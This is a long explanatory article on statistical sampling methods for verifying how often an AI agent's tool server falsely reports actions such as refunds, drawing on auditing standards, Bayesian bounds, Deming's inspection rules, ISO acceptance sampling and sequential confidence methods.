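A Bayesian calculation does give a probability for this particular server, but the user has to state in advance how likely they think each divergence rate is. A convenient way to do so is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* divergences in *a* + *b* calls. This is the prior. After *x* divergences in *n* calls, the updated distribution is

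Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*)

The Bayesian upper bound is the rate below which 95 percent of this distribution lies. With the prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, 300 clean checks give Beta(1, 301) and a bound of 0.99 percent. This is almost the same as the earlier bound, but it means that, if the prior is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.99 percent.

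Suppose the shop also checked 300 calls in September, found no divergences, and has not changed the server since. It can use September's Beta(1, 301) as the prior for October. Another 300 clean checks in October give Beta(1, 601), and the bound falls to 0.50 percent. If the shop considers the September evidence only half as relevant, it can count those 300 calls as 150, which gives Beta(1, 451) and a bound of 0.66 percent.

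*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues for using prior information. In its example, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. An older agent had caused reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, so the paper uses a prior with that average and a 95 percent chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75 percent. With this prior, the bound after 167 patients is 0.11 percent.

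They also criticise the idea that a neutral prior avoids the issue. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) are common choices for someone who claims to know nothing, but for 300 clean checks the first gives an upper bound of 0.99 percent and the second 0.64 percent. Both also assign half their probability to rates above 50 percent, which few people would believe of a working server.

A deliberately high bound can also mislead when it is used in a further calculation. One of the three researchers had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results in the screening programme. Estimating the test's false-positive rate with the rule of three gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder. Using the average of the researchers' Bayesian distribution instead gave 5.3 percent, because a lower false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely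 to be correct. The shop would therefore do better to use an average when budgeting for losses and the upper bound when deciding whether to trust the server.

Auditing standards also allow a smaller sample when other evidence supports the conclusion. In the PCAOB's model, an auditor who would otherwise accept a 5 percent risk of missing a serious misstatement can accept 33 percent if internal controls would stop half of such misstatements and other procedures would catch 70 percent of the rest. In the zero-divergence formula, with a tolerable rate of 5 percent, this change reduces the number of clean checks needed from 59 to 22.

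The objection to this approach is that the bound can depend mostly on the prior. The contrast-agent prior is nominally worth only 28 patients, yet it cut the bound to about a sixteenth. If the shop used it for the tool server, 300 clean checks would give a bound of 0.06 percent, or about 25 calls a month. But that prior would put the bound at 0.75 percent before anyone checked a call, so a vendor that chose the prior could pass its own server with very little testing.

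September's checks are weak evidence about October's divergence rate if the vendor rewrote the refund code in between. Only calls that someone has compared with the affected system belong in the prior, because a logged report of success may be wrong. A vendor that entered 40,000 logged confirmations as clean checks would get a bound below 0.01 percent without examining a single account.

For its own planning, a shop can reasonably count earlier state checks of the same version, since ignoring them wastes evidence. When a vendor and a customer have to agree on whether the server passes, they should use the bound from the current sample alone, because neither side can lower it by choosing a more favourable prior. If the vendor wants credit for its record, it can also publish the bound that includes earlier checks, along with the prior and the checks used to calculate it.

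## Choosing the sample size by what is at stake

So far, the shop has sampled 300 calls for convenience, because checking them takes about 50 hours. Even if all 300 checks are clean, there could still plausibly be about 400 false reports a month, and whether the shop can live with that depends on how much harm they would do. As early as 1942, Harold Dodge, a pioneer of sampling inspection, described a system that varied the amount and severity of inspection with the importance of what was at issue, according to a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute.

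### From an acceptable loss to a number of checks

The user needs three figures: the number of calls *N*, the average cost *L* of a divergence that nobody catches, and the total loss *A* that the user is willing to bear over the same period. The tolerable rate is

*p* = *A* / (*N* × *L*)

Solving the earlier formula for a clean sample then gives the number of checks, rounded up:

*n* = ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*)

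Suppose the shop has a second tool server that only adds notes to orders, also with 40,000 calls a month. A missing or duplicate note wastes about a minute of an employee's time, or 50 cents, and the shop can accept losing $1,000 a month this way. That allows 2,000 divergences in 40,000 calls, a tolerable rate of 5 percent. If 59 randomly chosen calls show no divergence, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below that.

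The main server's 40,000 calls move $2,000,000, an average of $50 each. If an undetected divergence costs the full $50 and the shop can bear a loss of $2,000 a month on this server, it can tolerate only 40 divergences, or 0.1 percent. It then needs 2,995 clean checks, about 500 hours of work. With 300 clean checks, it would have to accept losing up to about $20,000 a month. The shop could accept that risk, pay someone to automate the checks, or stop relying on the server for its largest payments. It could also check large payments more often than small ones, which requires a different sampling design.

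The cost of a divergence often differs from the value of the call. When the server reports a $20 refund that it never issued, the shop still has the money. If one in four of these customers complains, and each complaint costs $40 to handle, the average cost is $10 plus whatever the shop loses when customers leave. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, argues that damage to a manufacturer's reputation makes up most of the cost of a defective part and is hard to quantify. The shop can still calculate the sample size for a low and a high estimate of *L*. Doubling *L* halves the tolerable rate and roughly doubles the sample.

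The accepted sampling risk matters less than the tolerable rate. The table gives the number of clean checks for several combinations.

| Tolerable rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more checks, and it cuts the risk of accepting a server at the tolerable rate from 5 to 1 percent. Reducing the tolerable rate itself to a fifth takes five times as many checks.

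These are the smallest samples that can support the conclusion, and a good server will often fail tests this small. If the true rate is 0.2 percent, a sample of 299 will contain at least one divergence, and so fail, 45 percent of the time. A sample of 473 can contain one divergence and still show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, and the same server would fail that test only 24 percent of the time. A user who expects a few divergences should therefore plan a larger sample from the start.

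### The auditors' table and its 5 percent rate

The GAO manual of June 2026 gives government auditors a table for testing whether staff follow a financial control, such as approving invoices before payment. The table uses 90 percent confidence and a tolerable rate of 5 percent, and assumes a population of more than 5,000 items.

| Sample size | Deviations allowed |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 78 | 1 |
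| 105 | 2 |
| 132 | 3 |
| 158 | 4 |

The binomial formula gives the same sizes, except that it gives 77 items for one deviation. An auditor who expects no deviations can choose 45 items, and one who expects some can start at a lower row of the table.

The auditor should make that choice before seeing the results. The GAO manual generally advises against enlarging a sample afterwards unless the auditor planned for it. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed six large firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* and found that practice varies. Two firms said that an auditor who finds a deviation can double the sample and accept the control if no more turn up. If the initial sample is 45 and the control fails 5 percent of the time, this raises the chance of accepting it from 10 to 12 percent.

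A tolerable rate of 5 percent is common in auditing. Most of the surveyed firms that gave figures for tests of controls use tolerable rates between 5 and 10 percent and plan for no deviations, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items. These rates are much too lenient for a shop's refunds and payments. On the main server, 5 percent is 2,000 divergences a month, which would cost $100,000 at $50 each.

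Auditors can tolerate such a rate because a deviation from a control is usually not itself a financial error. The PCAOB gives the example of a payment that was properly authorised and recorded but lacks evidence of approval. It expects misstatements to occur at a lower rate than deviations. This reasoning does not apply to tool calls, because a divergence means that the server has already given the agent false information.

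If each call had an independent 5 percent chance of diverging, 40 percent of ten-call sessions would contain at least one divergence. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a similar example in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. When a car boot has 70 welded joints, a welder who fails only once in 2,100 joints still produces a leak in about one boot in 30.

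For the server that adds notes to orders, 5 percent is reasonable because it follows from the shop's own estimate of the cost. Even there, the shop should hesitate to copy the 90 percent confidence level. According to the GAO manual, auditors generally use that level because they also learn about the controls from other tests, interviews and observation, which a shop with only a spot check doesn't have.

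### When other controls also watch the server

If the shop does have other ways to notice a bad server, it may be able to accept more risk in the sample. The earlier example of an auditor who could accept a 33 percent risk instead of 5 percent comes from a formula in the appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

In an audit, each term concerns a misstatement as large as the auditor can tolerate. The table also gives a counterpart for the shop, which wants to know whether more than 1 percent of calls diverge.

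| Term | In an audit | For the tool server | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR, audit risk | The accepted risk that the misstatement survives all the auditor's work | The accepted risk that a rate above 1% escapes every control | 5% |
| IR, inherent risk | The risk that it arises in the absence of controls | The risk that the rate is above 1% | 100% |
| CR, control risk | The risk that the company's controls neither prevent nor detect it | The risk that a nightly comparison with the payment company's records does not reveal it | 50% |
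| AP | The risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it, given that the controls did | The risk that customer complaints do not reveal it either | 30% |
| TD, test of details | The risk the auditor can accept that the sample misses it, given that everything else did | The same for the spot check | 33% |

With these values, TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 percent. The clean sample needed for a 1 percent tolerable rate falls from 299 calls to about 110. Auditors make adjustments of this size. The firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed use confidence levels from 30 to about 95 percent when they test individual transactions and balances, depending on their other evidence. One firm allows 30 percent confidence if the account is low-risk and its other procedures work well. A 1 percent tolerable rate would then require only 36 clean checks.

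Applying the formula to a tool server is only an analogy. The PCAOB describes it as a planning aid that leaves out some relevant factors, and warns that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests. Risk levels from auditing may not suit a tool server either. An auditor examines the company's controls before putting a number on CR, whereas a shop may guess that its nightly comparison works half the time.

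CR is the chance that the nightly comparison fails to reveal a problem, not the chance that it misses any one divergence. If 1 percent of calls diverge and the comparison catches each divergence with a probability of one half, it will raise about 200 alarms a month, so CR is close to zero. A CR of 50 percent makes sense if the shop doubts that the comparison can detect this kind of fault at all, for example because it covers refunds but not address changes.

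If staff repair the 200 divergences before they do any harm, the shop can instead count the repairs as lowering the average loss. This doubles the tolerable rate to 2 percent and reduces the sample to 149. But the shop should not also use the comparison to justify a sampling risk of 33 percent, which would cut the sample to 55, because that would count the same control twice.

### Do the controls fail independently?

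The PCAOB calls the risks in its formula independent, but it defines AP as the risk that the other procedures miss a misstatement *given that* the company's controls have already missed it. Multiplying conditional risks like this is valid whether or not the controls are independent. It is a mistake to use each control's overall failure rate as if it were the conditional one.

Suppose the nightly comparison misses half of all bad servers and customer complaints miss 30 percent. If the two fail independently, 15 percent of bad servers get past both, as in the table. But they may miss the same servers. Neither is likely to reveal that an address update also erased a customer's opt-out from advertising, since no money moves and the customer may never notice. In the worst case, the comparison also misses every bad server that complaints miss, so 30 percent get past both. AP is then 60 percent,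 and the allowable sampling risk is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.6), or 17 percent. The shop needs 179 clean checks. If it stops at 110, the risk that a bad server goes undetected is about 10 percent, twice the intended 5 percent.

The spot check can also miss the same errors as the other controls. If the checker and the nightly comparison use the same faulty export from the payment company, a larger sample won't help. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that errors in the checking itself are negligible.

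The formula can also imply that no sample is needed. If the shop believes that the comparison would miss a bad server 10 percent of the time and that complaints would miss half of those cases, the combined risk is already 5 percent, and the PCAOB notes that the planned test may then be unnecessary. But guessed percentages would be a poor reason to skip the test. The shop could first plant known faults in the data that the comparison reads and count how many the comparison catches. Until then, 299 checks is safer, and the shop can treat the other controls as extra protection.

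### Deming's case against sampling

Deming rejected the idea of an intermediate sample size altogether. Under his rule for parts arriving at a factory, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, *k*₂ the cost of letting a defective one through, and *p* the share of defective parts. If the factory inspects a fraction *f* of the parts at random, the average cost per part is approximately

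*f* · *k*₁ + (1 − *f*) · *p* · *k*₂

The cost changes linearly as *f* goes from 0 to 1, so it is lowest at one of those two values. Inspecting nothing costs least when *p* is below *k*₁/*k*₂, and inspecting everything costs least when *p* is above it.

Suppose an automatic state check costs the shop $0.05 and an undetected divergence costs $20. The break-even divergence rate is 0.05/20, or 0.25 percent. The table shows the expected monthly cost of checks and undetected divergences for 40,000 calls.

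| True divergence rate | Check none | Check 300 | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $800 | $809 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $8,000 | $7,955 | $2,000 |

A sample of 300 is not the cheapest choice in either row. At a rate of 1 percent, it saves $45, while checking everything would save $6,000.

Deming describes a bank department in an example he credits to William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company. Checking a transaction costs 25 cents, and correcting an error later costs $500, so the break-even rate is 0.05 percent. The department's error rate is at best one in 1,000, twice the break-even rate, so the bank should check every transaction. Deming adds that a person checking such work may find only half of the errors, or at best two in three. He recommends that two people process each transaction separately and a machine compare the results.

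The rule assumes that a divergence does no harm once someone finds it. That is reasonable for a faulty part that a worker can replace before assembly, or a missing refund that the shop can still issue, but not for an irreversible payment that someone checks three weeks later. For such calls, *k*₂ should include only the loss that the check can still prevent, which may be very little. The break-even rate depends just as much on the price of a check. If a person needs ten minutes and costs $30 an hour, a check costs $5 and the break-even rate for a $20 loss is 25 percent, so checking every routine refund by hand would almost never pay.

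Deming supports his rule with a theorem that Alexander Mood published in 1943. Suppose each item is defective with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. An inspector draws *n* items at random from a batch of *N* and finds *s* defective ones, leaving *r* among the rest. In Deming's version, the joint probability of *r* and *s* is

[C(*N* − *n*, *r*) · *p*^*r* · (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *n* − *r*)] × [C(*n*, *s*) · *p*^*s* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*)]

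This is the product of an expression containing only *r* and one containing only *s*, so the two numbers are independent. If the shop knew that its server diverged in exactly 0.5 percent of calls, it would expect 198.5 divergences among the 39,700 unchecked calls whether the sample contained none or five. Using the sample to decide whether to check the rest would then be no better than tossing a coin, as Deming puts it.

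Finding more divergences in a sample can mean that fewer remain among the other calls. Deming cites an example by I. D. Hill in which one of 20 machines produces only defective items and every batch contains equal numbers from each machine. Similarly, if a tool server ran as 20 copies that took calls in strict rotation, and one copy was broken, exactly 2,000 of the 40,000 calls would diverge. A sample with 25 divergences would leave 1,975 among the rest, while a sample with five would leave 1,995.

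### The reply: the rate is unknown and can change

The theorem is correct, but it assumes the rate is known, and the shop draws a sample because it doesn't know the rate. Both halves of Deming's rule also require that knowledge. He stresses that people who don't know their quality should not adopt "no inspection" as a policy. A factory should adopt it only if past records show that even its worst deliveries will be below the break-even rate, or that the process is stable with an average below that rate. Even then, he advises looking at some of the incoming material.

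The shop uses a sample to find out whether the server's rate is above or below break-even. At 95 percent confidence, 1,197 clean checks put the upper bound at 0.25 percent. They cost about $60, compared with $2,000 for checking every call. The 300 clean checks are not enough because they don't rule out rates between 0.25 and 1 percent, at which checking every call would be cheaper. So when a cheap automatic check exists, the shop should set its tolerable rate no higher than the break-even rate, even if it could afford a larger loss.

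Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, distinguishes enumerative studies, which estimate how many units in a fixed list belong to some class, from analytic studies, which guide action on the process that will produce future units. Estimating how many of October's 40,000 calls diverged is an enumerative problem. Deming accepts that a large sample gives a good estimate of the rest of a batch, even when the sample and the rest are uncorrelated in Mood's sense. Deciding whether to trust the server in November is an analytic problem, and no sample of October's calls can settle it if the server changes before then.

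When quality swings unpredictably around the break-even rate, even Deming allows sampling. He calls this a state of chaos, and recommends either inspecting everything or following rules that Joyce Orsini worked out in a 1982 dissertation:

- If a failure costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, inspect everything.
- If it costs at least 10 but less than 1,000 times as much, inspect a sample of 200. Accept the rest if the sample is clean, and inspect the rest if it is not.
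- If it costs less than 10 times as much, inspect nothing.

Each failure costs the shop 400 times as much as a check, so Orsini's rule has it sample 200 calls. Suppose each month's version of the server is equally likely to diverge in 0.1 percent of calls or in 2 percent, and the shop can't tell which. Checking nothing costs $8,400 a month on average, checking everything costs $2,000, and following Orsini's rule costs about $1,630. If the shop knew each version's rate in advance, its average cost would be $1,400, so the rule achieves more than half of the possible saving over checking everything. Mood's theorem still holds within each version, but sampling helps because the shop can use the results to judge which version it probably has.

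A 1960 paper by the statistician Anders Hald gives a more general answer. According to an abstract of the paper, it derives the sampling plans with the lowest average cost for any prior distribution of quality. The user has to supply that distribution, which is largely guesswork for a new server. Orsini's rules are cruder but need only the two costs.

Classical sampling plans were also partly meant to protect against sudden change. According to Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, their designers added restrictions to guard against outliers. In a keynote speech in India, *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) said that economic production needs a plan for accepting or rejecting batches as much as it needs a specification for a single item. By 1986, however, he regretted that textbooks, including his own, gave these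 plans so much space. He also said in 1971 that a process has a measurable capability only while it is in statistical control, meaning that its variation is stable. A tool server whose vendor updates it every week may never reach that state.

Baudin's example shows how good a record must be before sampling loses most of its value. A car-parts supplier has delivered a million units, three of them defective. If its performance has not changed, the next delivery of 1,000 has a 99.6 percent chance of containing no defective unit, and inspecting 260 of them and finding no defects raises this only to 99.7 percent. With that history, Baudin treats a single defective unit as strong evidence that something has changed, and would inspect every unit until the supplier has recovered. A shop with 300 clean checks has a much shorter record, so one divergence in its next sample could be either a new fault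 or an old one that the first 300 checks happened to miss.

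## Accepting a server and continuing to check it over time

A shop that keeps using a tool server has to decide repeatedly whether to keep trusting it. Manufacturers who buy parts in bulk make similar decisions by acceptance sampling. They check a random sample of *n* items from a lot, which is a batch they accept or reject as a whole. If the sample contains no more than *c* bad items, they accept the lot, and otherwise they reject it. The number *c* is called the acceptance number.

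### A lot of tool calls

The buyer decides what counts as a lot. Under *7 CFR Part 43*, a set of US federal rules on sampling, an inspection lot may differ from a production lot or a shipping lot. For a tool server, a lot could be a calendar month, a week, or 10,000 consecutive calls. All the calls in a lot should go to the same version of the server. Shorter lots give faster verdicts, but each needs about as many checks as a longer one, because population size hardly affects the required sample size.

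The main international standard for this kind of sampling is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*. Its second edition (1999) lists "data or records" and "administrative procedures" among the things it covers, so logged calls fit. The shop cannot return a month of refunds the way a factory can return a bad lot, so it should decide in advance what to do if a month fails. One sensible rule is for the shop to check the rest of that month's calls to the faulty tool, repair what it can, and stop agents from relying on unchecked results until someone has found the cause.

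### Two plans compared

The operating characteristic curve of a plan gives the chance that a server passes, for each true divergence rate *p*:

*P*(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* = 0, …, *c*

This is the same sum that gave the upper bound earlier, but here the user fixes *n* and *c* and lets *p* vary. The table compares a plan of 300 checks that allows no divergences with one of 630 checks that allows two.

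| True divergence rate | Chance of passing: 300 checks, none allowed | Chance of passing: 630 checks, two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The plans are equally good at stopping a server that diverges in 1 percent of calls, but the smaller plan is more likely to fail a good server. At a true divergence rate of 0.1 percent, it fails the server about 26 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for the larger plan. The larger plan's 330 extra checks take 55 hours at ten minutes each, which may be less work than investigating a false alarm every four months.

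To choose a plan, the user sets two rates. The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the highest rate the user considers satisfactory; *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes it as an agreed maximum. The limiting quality is a rate so high that a server with it should rarely pass. Suppose the shop sets these at 0.1 and 1 percent. The producer's risk is the chance of failing a server at the AQL, which is 26 percent under the first plan and 3 percent under the second. The consumer's risk is the chance of passing a server at the limiting quality, which is 5 percent under both. ISO (1985), a companion standard for isolated lots that has since been replaced, usually kept the consumer's risk below 10 percent.

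A plan reliably rejects only servers with mismatch rates at or above the limiting quality, not every server worse than the AQL. A server with a 0.5 percent mismatch rate, five times the shop's AQL, still passes the larger plan 39 percent of the time.

The shop can stop checking a server at the third divergence, because no later result can reverse the rejection. The GAO manual also lets auditors consider stopping once a sample exceeds its acceptance number, unless they need the remaining items to estimate the error rate.

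### Rules for tightening, relaxing and stopping

ISO 2859-1 is designed for a continuing series of lots, and its switching rules adjust the checks to the record so far. According to the third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), these rules are meant to protect the buyer automatically when quality falls and to let the buyer spend less on inspection when quality is consistently good. The third edition also adds a way to move to skip-lot sampling, in which the buyer leaves randomly chosen lots unchecked, and guidance on which producers and products should qualify.

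A chart that predates this edition, SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, sets out the numbers:

- Inspection moves from normal to tightened when two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail.
- It returns from tightened to normal after five consecutive lots pass.
- It stops altogether when five lots have failed under tightened inspection.
- It moves from normal to reduced when a running score of good results reaches 30, and back to normal as soon as one lot fails.

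The next table applies the first two rules to ten months of invented data. The shop checks 630 calls a month and allows two divergences under normal inspection and one under tightened inspection. The shop chose these acceptance numbers itself.

| Month | Inspection | Divergences found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Normal | 1 | Pass |
| November | Normal | 3 | Fail |
| December | Normal | 0 | Pass |
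| January | Normal | 4 | Fail (second in five months, so tighten) |
| February | Tightened | 2 | Fail |
| March | Tightened | 1 | Pass |
| April | Tightened | 0 | Pass |
| May | Tightened | 0 | Pass |
| June | Tightened | 1 | Pass |
| July | Tightened | 0 | Pass (fifth in a row, so return to normal) |

The server would have passed normal inspection in February despite its two divergences. Tightened inspection lowers the chance of accepting a server with a 0.5 percent divergence rate from 39 to 18 percent.

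The rules work poorly with a plan that fails good servers. If the shop ran 300 checks a month and allowed no mismatches, a server with a 0.1 percent mismatch rate would have a 39 percent chance of failing at least two months out of five, which triggers tightened inspection. With 630 checks and two mismatches allowed, the chance is less than 1 percent.

The switching rules are also slow for monthly lots. A server whose divergence rate jumps to 1 percent has to fail twice under normal inspection and five times under tightened inspection before the checks stop. That takes at least seven months, and the server produces about 2,800 divergences in that time. A factory can tolerate the delay because it refuses each bad lot. The shop can use the rules to decide how strictly to check, but it should stop relying on the server after the first failed month.

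### Credit for a clean record

ISO's *Acceptance sampling procedures by attributes* (2017), known as ISO 28593, fails a lot if its sample contains even one bad item. Samples shrink as the supplier builds up credit, which is the total number of items in all the lots accepted since the last failure. Unchecked items count too, so three months without a failure would give the shop's server a credit of 120,000 calls. A single bad item in a sample resets the credit to zero, and samples become relatively large again. The buyer inspects every item in a failed lot if it is the very first lot or if the lot before it also failed.

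In return, the standard sets a limit on the average share of bad items that reach the customer in the long run, called the average outgoing quality limit. Such a limit exists because good lots contain few bad items, and bad lots mostly fail and are then fully inspected to remove theirs. The most bad items get through when lots are of intermediate quality. Suppose, in a simpler scheme without credit, that the shop checks 300 of its 40,000 calls each month and, if it finds any divergence, checks all the calls and repairs every divergence. On average, at most 0.12 percent of calls, or 49 a month, would still have a divergence. This maximum occurs when the server's true rate is about 0.33 percent, and the shop would then have to check every call in 63 percent of months.

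This kind of guarantee suits a shop only if checks take little effort and divergences can be undone. ISO also requires that inspection errors be negligible, which is hard to achieve when divergences are rare. Even a good server, with a divergence rate of 0.1 percent, would lose all its credit in about one month in four with samples of 300. Samples are also smallest after the longest clean record, when a faulty update could do the most damage before anyone noticed.

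### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge published a plan in 1943 for production that arrives as a steady stream. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are good, and then checks only a random fraction *f*. When one of those turns out to be bad, the inspector goes back to checking every item. If each item is bad independently with probability *p*, the long-run share of items checked is

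*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) · (1 − *p*)^*i*)

Suppose software checks the shop's calls, with *i* = 300 and *f* = 1/20. At a divergence rate of 0.1 percent it checks about 7 percent of calls, at 1 percent about half, and at 2 percent about 96 percent. If the shop repairs every divergence it finds, the long-run share of calls that still diverge is *p* × (1 − *F*), which is at most about 0.51 percent for any *p*.

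The plan can respond before the end of a month, and it does most of the checking when the server is doing badly. It requires automatic checks, since a person who normally checks 90 calls a day cannot switch to checking 1,300. It also cannot react to a divergence until the effects are visible. If refunds have ten working days to complete, about 18,000 more calls may go through before the shop detects the first missing refund and returns to full checking. The 0.51 percent figure assumes that divergences are independent, so it is only a rough guide when they fill whole sessions.

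### Why an update restarts the evidence

ISO intends both standards for items from "one producer using one production process", to be applied separately to each producer or process when there are several. A new version of a server counts as a new process, so the shop should start a new lot, reset any credit to zero and treat the new version as unproven until it passes a full sample.

Servers change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in MCP's public registry and found that 51 percent had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 41 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning that the server kept its identifiers while its description or destination changed. The remote address of 370 servers moved to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, as Kraishan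 says, but existing users get no notice of them through the protocol. The registry doesn't record versions of tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with changing servers, reports that 55 percent of the tools it first recorded had been modified or withdrawn by the latest versions.

A server's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently even though the researchers had kept the version fixed. A changed response can have an innocent cause, such as new data in the service behind the tool, but it is a good reason to check the tool again. An unchanged response is less informative. ProbeID compares only responses, so a refund tool that still returns "refund issued" after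 it has stopped moving money would pass.

A company that uses hundreds of servers could miss most changes if it rechecks only the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this on 89 days of registry history. Rechecking the top 5 percent by past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Most of the others had no earlier changes to rank them by. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever the cryptographic hash of its description changes, and also rechecking every server periodically. That study concerns registry text, but a shop can do the same for its own server by hashing the tool definitions each day and starting a new lot when the hash changes.

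If a vendor updates the server every week and the shop wants at least 299 clean checks on each version, restarting the count each time takes about 1,300 checks a month. To need fewer, the shop could ask the vendor to bundle updates, or keep its evidence for tools whose code and dependencies demonstrably did not change. It should not keep that evidence just because the vendor calls an update minor, since a small change to the shared payment connection could affect every refund.

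### An allowance for old evidence

Some changes, such as a payment company gradually becoming slower, don't show up in a version number or a hash. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives evidence a validity period. Someone reviews the evidence when the period ends or when a declared dependency changes, whichever comes first. The organisation chooses the length of the period.

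Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, puts a number on the age of evidence. Banks approve some payments automatically because random audits of past approvals found little fraud, but the audit results arrive late and then grow old. Deng shows that past audits cannot limit today's error rate without some assumption about how much it may have changed. The method therefore adds an allowance *ρ* to the upper bound, equal to the largest assumed change per period multiplied by the average age of the audits. For a clean sample and a tolerable rate *p*, the number of checks becomes

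*n* = ln(*α*) / ln(1 − (*p* − *ρ*))

Suppose the shop tolerates a divergence rate of 1 percent and assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month. If its checks are two months old on average, it needs 373 clean checks instead of 299. If they are five months old on average, it needs 598. At ten months, no number is enough, because the allowance for the rise equals the entire tolerable rate.

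The allowance is hard to choose. In Deng's tests on online payments, raising it from zero to 2.5 percent of the risk limit per day cut the share that the bank could automate from 84 to 5 percent. In a separate set of synthetic account applications, an allowance of 10 percent of the limit per month made almost no difference. When Deng assumed half the true drift, the method approved an unsafe policy in up to 61 percent of simulations. Assuming one and a half times the true drift almost eliminated that error, but the method then approved only about 1 percent of safe policies. The shop can avoid much of this guesswork by basing its verdict on recent checks.

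### Looking at the results early

Someone who checks calls one after another will see the count as it grows. This is harmless if the shop finishes the planned sample before it passes the server, but it becomes a problem if the shop can stop early when the count looks good or add calls after a bad result.

Suppose the shop wants an upper bound of at most 1 percent on the divergence rate, at 95 percent confidence. It passes the server after 299 checks if none finds a divergence. Otherwise it continues to 473 checks and allows one divergence, then to 628 and allows two, and so on, up to 1,049 checks and five divergences. Any one of these plans, if chosen in advance, would pass a server with a true rate of exactly 1 percent no more than 5 percent of the time. Used in sequence, they pass it about 9 percent of the time by the third look and 13 percent by the sixth, because the server gets several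 chances to pass and the formula for each bound allows for only one.

To resist this temptation, the auditor can follow paragraph 440.02 of the GAO manual, which advises against unplanned enlargement of a sample and notes that enlarging a well-designed one will not usually change the result much. Under paragraph 450.23, the auditor should not evaluate an enlarged sample with the ordinary tables, because those tables assume a sample size chosen in advance.

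Each further look at an ordinary significance test adds another chance of a false rejection. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps looking without limit is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

### Confidence sequences and a bet against a bad server

A confidence sequence solves this by giving a new interval after every check, with at least the stated probability that every interval contains the true rate. The user can look at the results and stop at any time, or continue after reaching a verdict. *RiLACS* (2021) uses confidence sequences to audit elections. Officials draw ballots until every value in the interval would mean that the announced winner won, and they can draw more for reassurance without increasing the risk of confirming the wrong winner.

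One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet. Suppose a sceptic claims that the server diverges in at least 1 percent of calls, and the shop starts with $1 of play money to bet against that claim. The shop suspects that the true rate is about 0.1 percent, so it chooses these payoffs for each check:

- After a match, its money is multiplied by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009.
- After a divergence, its money is multiplied by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1.

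If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the shop loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a player in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, no matter when they stop. If the shop reaches $20, it can therefore reject the sceptic's claim with 95 percent confidence.

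With no divergences, the shop can accept the server after 332 checks, compared with 299 under the fixed plan. With one divergence, it needs 587 instead of 473. The extra checks are needed because the shop is allowed to look at the results at any time. For a server whose true divergence rate is 0.1 percent, the bet takes about 445 checks on average, fewer than the 630 in the larger acceptance plan, because the shop can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

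A poor guess can prevent a win, though any win is still just as trustworthy. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, the sceptic is wrong, but the shop's money will probably shrink over a long run of checks. Each divergence cuts the money to a tenth, and the 199 or so matches before the next one multiply it by only about six. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test bets that adjust the guess as results come in.

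To get an upper bound, the shop places a similar bet against every possible rate at once. The bound is the highest rate whose bet has never reached $20. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses this construction, with bets in both directions, to audit the labels in a dataset. The payoffs above assume that each sampled call goes back into the pool. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) handles draws from a fixed list without replacement, though this makes little difference for a few hundred calls out of 40,000.

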